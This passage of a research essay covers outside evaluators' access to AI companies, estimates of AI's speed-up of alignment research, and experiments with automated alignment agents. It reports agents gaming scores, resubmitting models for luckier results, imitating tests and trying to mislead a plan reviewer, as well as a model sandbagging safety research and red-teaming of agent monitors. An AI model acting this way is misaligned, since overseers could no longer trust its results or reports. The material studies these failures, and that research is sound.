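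METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, according to a German reprint of the report's opening (uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

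Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the redacted material included METR's analysis of what might slow AI research down. That analysis would also have been useful for estimating how much compute limits alignment research.

Separately from the eleven-week study, Anthropic also has embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company much as employees do. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

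METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The idea came from a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised something similar, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Evaluators may not be fully independent, since Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own.

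These arrangements add little to the alignment workforce. Six people are less than 1% of the 800 in the example, and their job is mainly to assess risks. Shorter placements have come closer to research. In 2026, METR sent an employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the systems that monitor its AI agents, and later sent another to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both projects found new vulnerabilities.

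In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release, and the UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. The institutes mostly test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), laws such as Illinois's SB 315 are starting to require some access.

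Researchers who work with a company do not always get access to its best models. According to Anthropic's call for fellows, the fellows mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-weight models and public APIs. The fellowship can therefore take on many people without giving them access to the company's systems, but someone may still need to check their results on Claude.

### Why companies restrict access

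Security is one reason companies limit access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and each outsider with access gives attackers another way in. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for public models in one and probed its public systems in the other, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Casper and colleagues reply that companies can manage this risk. They describe "de facto white-box" access, where researchers can run any experiment on a model through an API but can't copy its weights. Companies can also have outsiders work in secure rooms and sign the kind of confidentiality agreement that auditors sign in other industries. METR's company laptops and office space at Anthropic are a version of this. This arrangement works for six people, but it would be expensive for several hundred.

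Companies also want to keep commercial secrets from their competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason to withhold the causes of a company's speed-up, but a much weaker reason to withhold a way of finding backdoors, which would mostly help other companies make their models safer.

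METR has asked companies to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and state what they withheld. Even with such terms, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hold back. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with companies influenced which redactions it contested, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims. Other researchers can't build on a withheld result and may have to repeat the work.

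### Turning limited access into months

In the example, suppose people outside the companies do all the work on the longest chain, which takes 36 months with full access. Limited access could delay them in three ways. The size of each delay is a guess, except for the open-weight lag.

| Cause | Assumption | Added to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight lag | One step waits for an open model that shows the fault | 4 months |
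| Approval | Three tests on closed models, with a two-month wait for each | 6 months |
| Repeated work | A quarter of the work doesn't carry over to newer models, and repeating it takes half as long | 4.5 months |
| Total | | 14.5 months |

The lag adds to calendar time only once because open models keep improving. A team that starts four months behind is still about four months behind two years later, unless another step has to wait for a newer model. The approval delay adds time whenever a team needs approval. There is little evidence on how often results fail to carry over to frontier models, though one of Wen and colleagues' best methods gave almost no gain on a commercial model.

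The chain now takes 50.5 months, or 4.2 years. The whole programme takes 4.9 years without a compute limit, so the chain doesn't delay it if it runs alongside the other work. But repeating results takes labour. If the same share of all the work needs repeating, the required effort rises by an eighth to 5,625 researcher-years, and the programme takes 5.4 years, about six months longer.

A programme that started with 2,600 researchers would take 3 years with full access and 4.2 years with these delays. Access therefore matters more when labour is plentiful. Labour could soon be plentiful if AI agents do much of the research, but the agents would not shorten a two-month wait for a company's permission.

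For the same reason, a team with a near deadline that needs approval for three tests should apply before it is ready to run each one. If it applies two months before each test, the six months of waiting overlap with other work and the chain shortens to 44.5 months.

### Testing whether access is the limit

A team can imagine that a company grants all its access requests tomorrow, and see which dates in its plan move. If the finish date moves up more than it would with another researcher or twice the chips, access is the main limit. The team should ask for a particular kind of access, such as activations from one model for three months, because "more access" is too vague to put a date on. How long the access lasts also matters, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats the length of an evaluation as a separate part of access, alongside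 what evaluators can do with the model and what they know about it.

An interpretability project that aims to detect lying from a model's activations might need nine months to develop the method and three months to check it on a strong model. The team can do the first nine months of work on open-weight models, which give it more freedom than any API would. During that time, compute or staff will probably limit its pace.

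Whether access limits the pace depends on what the team wants to claim. If the project starts in December 2026 and only needs a model as good as today's best closed ones, an open-weight equivalent should exist before the method is ready in September 2027, because open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. Access then adds no delay. If the team wants to show that the method works on the best closed models of September 2027, it has to wait four to seven months for open models to catch up, so the project takes 16 to 19 months instead of 12. A company could prevent that delay by letting the team run the method on its models' activations through an API. If approval takes two or three months, the team should apply by June 2027.

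Full access to every frontier model would not much shorten a theory project such as the argument in Christiano's plan that teams of aligned assistants stay aligned, which the earlier table put at six months of thinking. The theorists are limited by how quickly they can find an argument and persuade others that it is right. They might later need access to check an assumption, for example that a certain kind of training gives models the goals its designers intended. That check would require training data and copies of the model saved during training, which few open-weight releases include.

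## Measure how much AI tools speed up human researchers

The dates so far assume that people do all the research without AI. Many researchers now have AI assistants write much of their code, so the programme should finish sooner. We correct for this with an AI multiplier, which is the field's output with AI divided by what its people would produce without it. In this section, the multiplier covers people who use AI as a tool. Section 8 covers agents that do research without people.

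### Speed, value and the pace of an organisation

People who say that AI makes them "three times faster" may mean that it speeds up one task or that it speeds up all their work. A researcher might spend 24 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 16 hours reading, planning and talking to colleagues. If an AI tool makes only the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 2.4 hours of coding plus the other 16 hours, or 18.4 hours in all, so the researcher works about 2.2 times faster overall.

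Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in the 1960s how little some programs gain from extra processors:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

where f is the share of the work that goes faster and s is how many times faster it goes. With f at 0.6 and s at 10, the total is 1 ÷ 0.46, or 2.2. Even if the coding took no time at all, the other 16 hours would remain, so the whole week's work could never go more than 2.5 times faster.

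Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of tasks, but people write more code when AI makes coding faster. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a project's data, which would have taken a long time to build by hand and isn't very important. If the researcher still spends 24 hours a week on code, the week produces work that would have taken 256 hours without AI (24 × 10 + 16). That is a speed uplift of 6.4, but the extra code is worth less than the code the researcher would have written anyway, so the value uplift is between 2.2 and 6.4.

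Where it falls depends on how well extra code can replace other work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses the kind of formula that section 5 applied to people and compute. If researchers divide their time sensibly,

value uplift = (f × s^(σ − 1) + 1 − f)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, and at σ = 1 it becomes s^f. For the researcher above, it gives these results:

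| Elasticity | Share of the week spent coding with AI | Value uplift | Speed uplift on the tasks now done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 32% | 2.9 times | 3.9 times |
| 1 | 60% | 4.0 times | 6.4 times |

The speed uplift on the old week's tasks is 2.2 in every row. In the bottom row, a person surveyed about how much faster they are could answer 2.2 or 6.4, depending on which tasks come to mind. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff tend to think of the tasks they do now, which makes their answers too high.

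An organisation speeds up less than its researchers do, because its experiments also need compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that the pace of AI research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers become 2.83 times as productive and compute doesn't change, the organisation goes 1.77 times as fast. To double its pace, the organisation would need its researchers to become about 3.5 times as productive.

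### What surveys and trials find

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median speed uplift was 3 times, and METR had expected it to be higher than the value uplift because people take on less valuable tasks once AI makes them quick to do.

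The sample is not representative. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. People who get a lot out of AI may have been more likely to reply. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

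METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff know how often people overestimate AI's help and correct for it. It says they may also do different work, which matters here because evaluating AI models is closer to alignment research than most software engineering is.

The overestimates METR's staff know about come from a trial in early 2025. METR gave 16 open-source developers a list of tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but it had increased it by about 20%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 / 0.8). If METR's survey respondents were wrong by the same factor, a reported uplift of 2 would really be about 1.3.

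That discount is probably too large for 2026. The tools have improved a great deal, and Kwa thinks the slowdown came partly from developers' inexperience with them. METR ran another trial in late 2025, but such trials are becoming impractical. According to Kwa, developers now want to use AI so much that METR could not run a randomised trial to measure the uplift. The people who gain most from AI also have the most reason to refuse to work without it, so a trial of those who agreed would probably underestimate the uplift.

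### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa uses a model to estimate how much more research that amounts to. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the simplest version of the model gives 8^0.5, or about 2.83 times as much research.

The overall speed-up barely depends on the elasticity, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 times for any σ from 0.5 to 2. At σ = 0.5, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to other work, so they must have become about 23 times faster at coding to produce eight times the code. At σ = 2, they would have spent more hours coding, so becoming less than five times faster was enough.

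An eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in useful code. AI probably helps less with the code that matters most, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-assisted code also tends to be longer. In the early-2025 trial, developers added perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for this too lowers the uplift to about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of the code hardly matters. For example, Kwa describes people at METR redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

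Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 for coding help alone. Some METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions, and only Claude has checked the mathematics.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of the eleven-week study described in section 6, estimates acceleration from the company's models instead of its code, by measuring how fast they improve on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

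Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. At 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule, that implies a researcher uplift of about 2.7, close to Kwa's 2.5. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both figures rest on Anthropic's data, and the 80% and the rule are guesses.

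Anthropic's staff put the effect much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's strongest internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much. By Greenblatt's rule, a twelvefold uplift would make the company almost four times as fast, which is outside the range METR considers plausible. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

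Outsiders can't check much of this because of the redactions described in section 6. The company also published a lower figure than it reported privately. In August it told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In METR's view, the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

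### What sceptics say

Some sceptics distrust anything staff report about themselves. In wunan's thread on the forum LessWrong, which predates METR's assessment, one commenter "basically just" didn't believe an Anthropic survey with a median uplift of 2, because the early-2025 trial had shown how badly people judge their own uplift. This is a strong objection to the Slack polls, but it doesn't apply to METR's benchmark estimate, which doesn't rely on people's views of their own productivity.

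METR lists several weaknesses in the benchmark estimate. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress look like acceleration. METR also gives reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

An earlier speed-up shows why the choice of benchmark matters. Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of AI progress around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Three of its four measures accelerated, but the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no sign of a speed-up. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier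 WeirdML V2 results, so it could have missed a change.

Few people expected an acceleration this large so soon. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) on the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029, measured by the extra compute that older methods would have needed to match each new model. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The METR figure of 1.9 is well short of threefold and uses a different measure, so it doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong.

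The doubts about easily checked tasks matter even more for alignment. Researchers can quickly see whether a benchmark score improved, but they may argue for months about whether an argument that a model is safe holds up. METR is less certain what its result means for broader, less well-specified tasks, which include many of the alignment problems that worry people most. I would not apply the doubling at Anthropic directly to alignment research.

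### What alignment researchers report

No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps alignment researchers, so the best evidence is what they say about their own projects. One interpretability researcher first estimated that 6 to 12 months of tooling improvements, with no improvement in the models, could make a project go 3 to 5 times faster than it would have a year earlier. The project involved coding many small variants of a method, running each in under an hour, scoring the results and repeating, and an agent could do a lot of that work.

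Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs took more than three hours and the results were harder to interpret. More of the work was deciding which variants made sense. The researcher still expected AI to speed up safety research more than they had once believed, but by less than in the first estimate.

Amdahl's law can reproduce a drop of that size. Suppose tools make coding and routine analysis five times faster. A project on toy models where those tasks are 90% of the work would go 3.6 times faster, and a project on real models where they are 50% would go 1.7 times faster. The percentages are invented, but they show that the speedup from the same tools can fall by about half when a researcher moves to a more realistic experiment.

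Theorists gain even less. If AI can speed up only 20% of a theorist's week, mostly literature searches and typesetting, the week's work can go at most 1.25 times as fast. They would gain much more if AI could help with the thinking, but a person would still have to check the argument.

### The example with a multiplier

A constant multiplier, m, raises the output of the starting workforce in the growth formula from section 2:

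T = ln(1 + rW ÷ (m × N₀)) ÷ r

In the example, rW ÷ N₀ is 1.191. A multiplier of 2 halves it to 0.596. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.467, and dividing by 0.1906 gives 2.45 years instead of 4.1. The researcher-years would be done in May 2029, but the longest chain still takes 3 years, so the programme finishes in December 2029. Any multiplier above about 1.5 gives the same finish date unless AI also shortens the chain.

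The table shows how long the 5,000 researcher-years take with other multipliers. The middle column adds the diminishing returns to headcount from section 4, with λ at 0.5. The last column also holds compute fixed and combines people and compute as in the Cobb-Douglas case in section 5.

| Multiplier | Growth only | With diminishing returns | With fixed compute as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 4.1 years | 4.9 years | 5.5 years |
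| 1.4 | 3.2 years | 3.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |
| 3 | 1.8 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 12 | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 1.7 years |

The programme takes at least 3 years, even where the table gives a shorter time. With fixed compute, researchers would need to be almost four times as productive before the chain became the limit. A team that can't get more chips therefore gains much less from AI tools, but a multiplier of 3 instead of 1.4 still shortens its programme by nearly a year and a half.

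The middle column assumes that a researcher who gets twice as much done produces as much as two researchers whose work doesn't overlap. That may be too generous. If everyone uses similar tools to run the same cheap experiments, the extra output will overlap much as newcomers' work does. Treating the speedup as extra researchers would cut a multiplier of 2 to 1.41, and the 5,000 researcher-years would take 3.7 years instead of 2.7.

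AI tools shorten the chain only if they speed up the steps in it. Suppose half of the chain's 3 years is spent waiting for training runs, approvals and reviewers, and AI makes the other half go twice as fast. The chain then takes 2.25 years, and the parallel work, at 2.45 years, becomes the limit again. A team with a near deadline should therefore assign its best tools, and the people who use them best, to the steps that others are waiting for.

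Assuming a constant multiplier may also be too cautious. METR's survey respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. If the multiplier starts at 2 and keeps growing by a quarter each year, the parallel work takes 2.0 years. But the same tools help companies build more capable AI, which can bring the deadline closer (section 10).

### Choosing a multiplier without counting the same help twice

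If the estimate of required effort already includes some help from AI, a problem described in section 1, the multiplier should cover only the improvement since then. The survey's figures of 1.3, 2 and 2.5 give a rough way to make the adjustment, by dividing the uplift expected during the programme by the uplift behind the estimate:

| Tools behind the effort estimate | Tools during the programme | Multiplier | Time for 5,000 researcher-years |
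|---|---|---|---|
| None | March 2026 | 2 | 2.5 years |
| March 2025 | March 2026 | 1.54 | 3.0 years |
| March 2026 | March 2027, as forecast | 1.25 | 3.5 years |
| March 2026 | March 2026 | 1 | 4.1 years |

Someone who asks a team in 2026 how long a project would take, and then applies the full multiplier of 2, will estimate 3 years for the programme (the length of the chain) instead of 4.1. Asking the team which tools its estimate assumed avoids this error. If nobody knows, the estimator should run the calculation with and without the full multiplier.

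Compute can also be counted twice. METR's 1.9 describes the pace of a whole company, so it already reflects any shortage of chips, and it includes causes other than AI. An estimate that uses 1.9 as its multiplier should not also apply the compute limit from section 5. An estimate that keeps the compute limit needs a figure for researchers' output, such as Kwa's 2.5 or the 1.4 to 2 from METR's survey. Those figures probably include some work that agents do alone while their users are busy elsewhere, so adding a separate workforce of AI agents would count that work twice.

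It seems reasonable to assume that the AI tools of 2026 make alignment researchers twice as fast as they would be without AI, though any multiplier from 1.4 to 3 is defensible. A lower multiplier suits theory and slow experiments on large models, and a higher one suits small experiments that agents can code and score.

A team can improve on these figures with its own records. It needs the share of time each activity took before the team adopted AI, and a fair guess at how much faster each one now goes. If coding took 40% of the time and now goes four times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 1.4. This is a cautious estimate of the gain in value, because it leaves out worthwhile work that the team does only because AI made it quick. METR recommends asking managers how much more valuable their staff's work has become, because it thinks managers might give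 better-grounded and less biased answers. A team could ask its research leads the same question and use their estimate and the calculated speedup as a range.

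## Decide which alignment work AI agents can do themselves

The multiplier in section 7 applies to people who use AI as a tool. An agent that takes a project from idea to result could save far more of a researcher's time. Agents could take over some of the example's 5,000 researcher-years, but how many depends on which tasks they do well and how much time people must spend checking their results.

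### Kinds of work

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work into three kinds:

- Empirical research means designing and running experiments, once somebody has decided what to aim for.
- Conceptual research means working out what to aim for, how to get there and how to measure progress, mostly by theory and judgement.
- Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or by having another AI system supervise its training.

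Agents are best suited to empirical research, because it needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, which companies are already trying to automate. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of tests and measures as conceptual, although researchers usually do it alongside their experiments. He gives good measures priority over automating experiments sooner, because good measures become more valuable if agents learn to raise a score before they can tell which scores are worth raising.

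Poor measures could also spoil direct work. Cotton-Barratt thinks researchers may become better at training aligned systems than at measuring how aligned those systems are. If so, choosing the training method with the best score could produce a worse system than following the researchers' own judgement.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. He is most optimistic about automating work that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, because developers can train agents on the results and see whether they improve. Tasks where the aim is to increase a number are the easiest to check. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of doing it. Conceptual research is the hardest to check, for the reason given in section 1.

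### One well-measured problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on a problem with a single clear score. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

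gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model, the student, reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% using the teacher's labels recovers 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%.

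The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 0.97, at about $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own isolated computer, shared findings and code with the others, and started with a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also describes a run without those directions, in which the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score. Making the agents follow a fixed workflow also worsened their results.

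The best method also worked on other tasks after the team adjusted its settings but not its design. It recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was about twice the best human-tuned result. Another of the agents' methods recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. That method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

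A test on Claude Sonnet 4 found no gain beyond noise (section 5). Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective one, but according to the full report by Wen and colleagues, it had scored 0.78 on the chat task. Nobody seems to have published a test of the 0.97 method on a commercial model.

The agents also tried to game the score in ways the researchers had not predicted:

- They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they changed the answer to one uncertain example at a time and watched the score to learn the correct label.
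- They trained the same method with many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked.

When one loophole was closed, the agents found others. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the gamed entries. Wen and colleagues kept maths and coding out of the main search because those tasks were too easy to game, and they recommend testing every agent-made method on data the agents have never used.

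### Ten alignment failures

The next study dealt with faults that users might meet. It first appeared in August, and section 1 describes that version. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) have since revised the paper and weakened the claim in its title by dropping the word "Reliably". It is now called *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours to improve a small model on three to five public tests. Each method was scored by the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. Scores were averaged across the tests in a way that gave a method zero overall if it made no gain on any one of them. A second AI system read the agents' code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers also disqualified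 methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours and could not revise a method after seeing its results. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures.

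The most quoted comparison is for deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, each chosen from roughly 150, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Having more tries also raises the best score by chance. If 150 equally good methods differed only through noise that follows a bell curve, the top one would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

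Another 30 runs started from a human idea and did no better than 30 runs without one. This suggests that agents don't need a researcher to pick the direction when the target is clear. But both groups began by reading the same published research, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

The final experiment was the test from section 5 on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent ran on a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5. The best solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, and used only about 2,400 training examples. But the agents had tuned those examples to an automated audit of the same ten failures that produced the score, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other problems. The test also doesn't show whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks.

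An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. According to Chen and colleagues, 26 agents resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, 10 built training data that imitated a test, and 8 tried to mislead the system that reviewed their plans, with some doing more than one. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models might not.

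### Why neither study gives a general speed-up

We can't calculate a speed-up from either study, because neither shows how long people would take to reach the same result as the agents. The two researchers in April stopped at 0.23, and nobody knows whether they would have needed a month or several years to reach 0.97. The August volunteers had one attempt each.

Both studies also began with a way to measure success, and developing one is the hard part of many projects. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because it has one objective measure, and says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. The August failures already had public tests, which the researchers checked extensively before using them. Suppose that, on a new problem, people need three months to build a trustworthy test and two more to find a method that does well on it. If agents find the method in two days,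 they do that step about 30 times faster, but the whole project still takes a little over three months instead of five, which is only about 1.6 times faster.

Researchers would learn more about what to delegate from a broader set of tasks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes one large benchmark for safety research, made of tasks with numerical scores that anyone can verify. These might include resisting jailbreaks, or auditing games in which the agent has to find a fault planted in a model. A few benchmarks already cover single skills, such as AuditBench for auditing, but none covers the whole field.

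The benchmark could also reveal models that deliberately do badly at safety research, a behavior OpenAI recently reported finding in GPT-6 Astra. But it would not measure how much AI speeds up work that has no metric to improve. As frmsaul says, people have to decide which metrics matter, and some questions are hard to turn into a metric, such as whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models.

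### Open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on research without a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for chips to answer each question, and the researchers who wrote the original paper graded the agent's paper. One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was how to control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model's data has changed.

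The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven study co-authors who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents did badly at deciding what to do next. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five.

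The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. Both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had similar problems, although that agent ran out of money after about two days.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have affected the design. They also plan to test newer models. Still, the graders' complaints were severe and specific, and giving the agents more time would probably not have fixed the problems they described.

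Automated reviews are more favorable. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 5.45 on an automated reviewer's scale, against 5.42 for human submissions to ICLR, another leading conference. Accepted human papers averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34. The score barely separates papers that experts accepted from those they rejected, so it is weak evidence that an agent's paper is good. Expert graders are more reliable but much slower. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because each review took an expert days.

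### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) treats work that looks good but is wrong as a greater concern than obviously bad work, which wastes a few days of reviewers' time. It separates crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photo shows a bus. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

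Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models on human approval, which removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce more work, which puts reviewers under pressure to read faster.

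Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a one in five chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten mislead would be about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a one in five chance of being false, that chance rises to one in five. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions.

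In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these, but in alignment that experiment may be the release of a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make agents reliable on such tasks, and both have unsolved problems. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check, but they couldn't easily confirm that the skill carries over. Or people could break a hard judgement into easier ones, but they would still have to combine answers that may share an error. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents regularly condense a large body of research into a few new results for people to check.

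### The case for optimism

Checking AI agents' work may be much quicker than doing it. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them, as might be expected for a problem with a reliable score. They expect agents' ideas to become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results.

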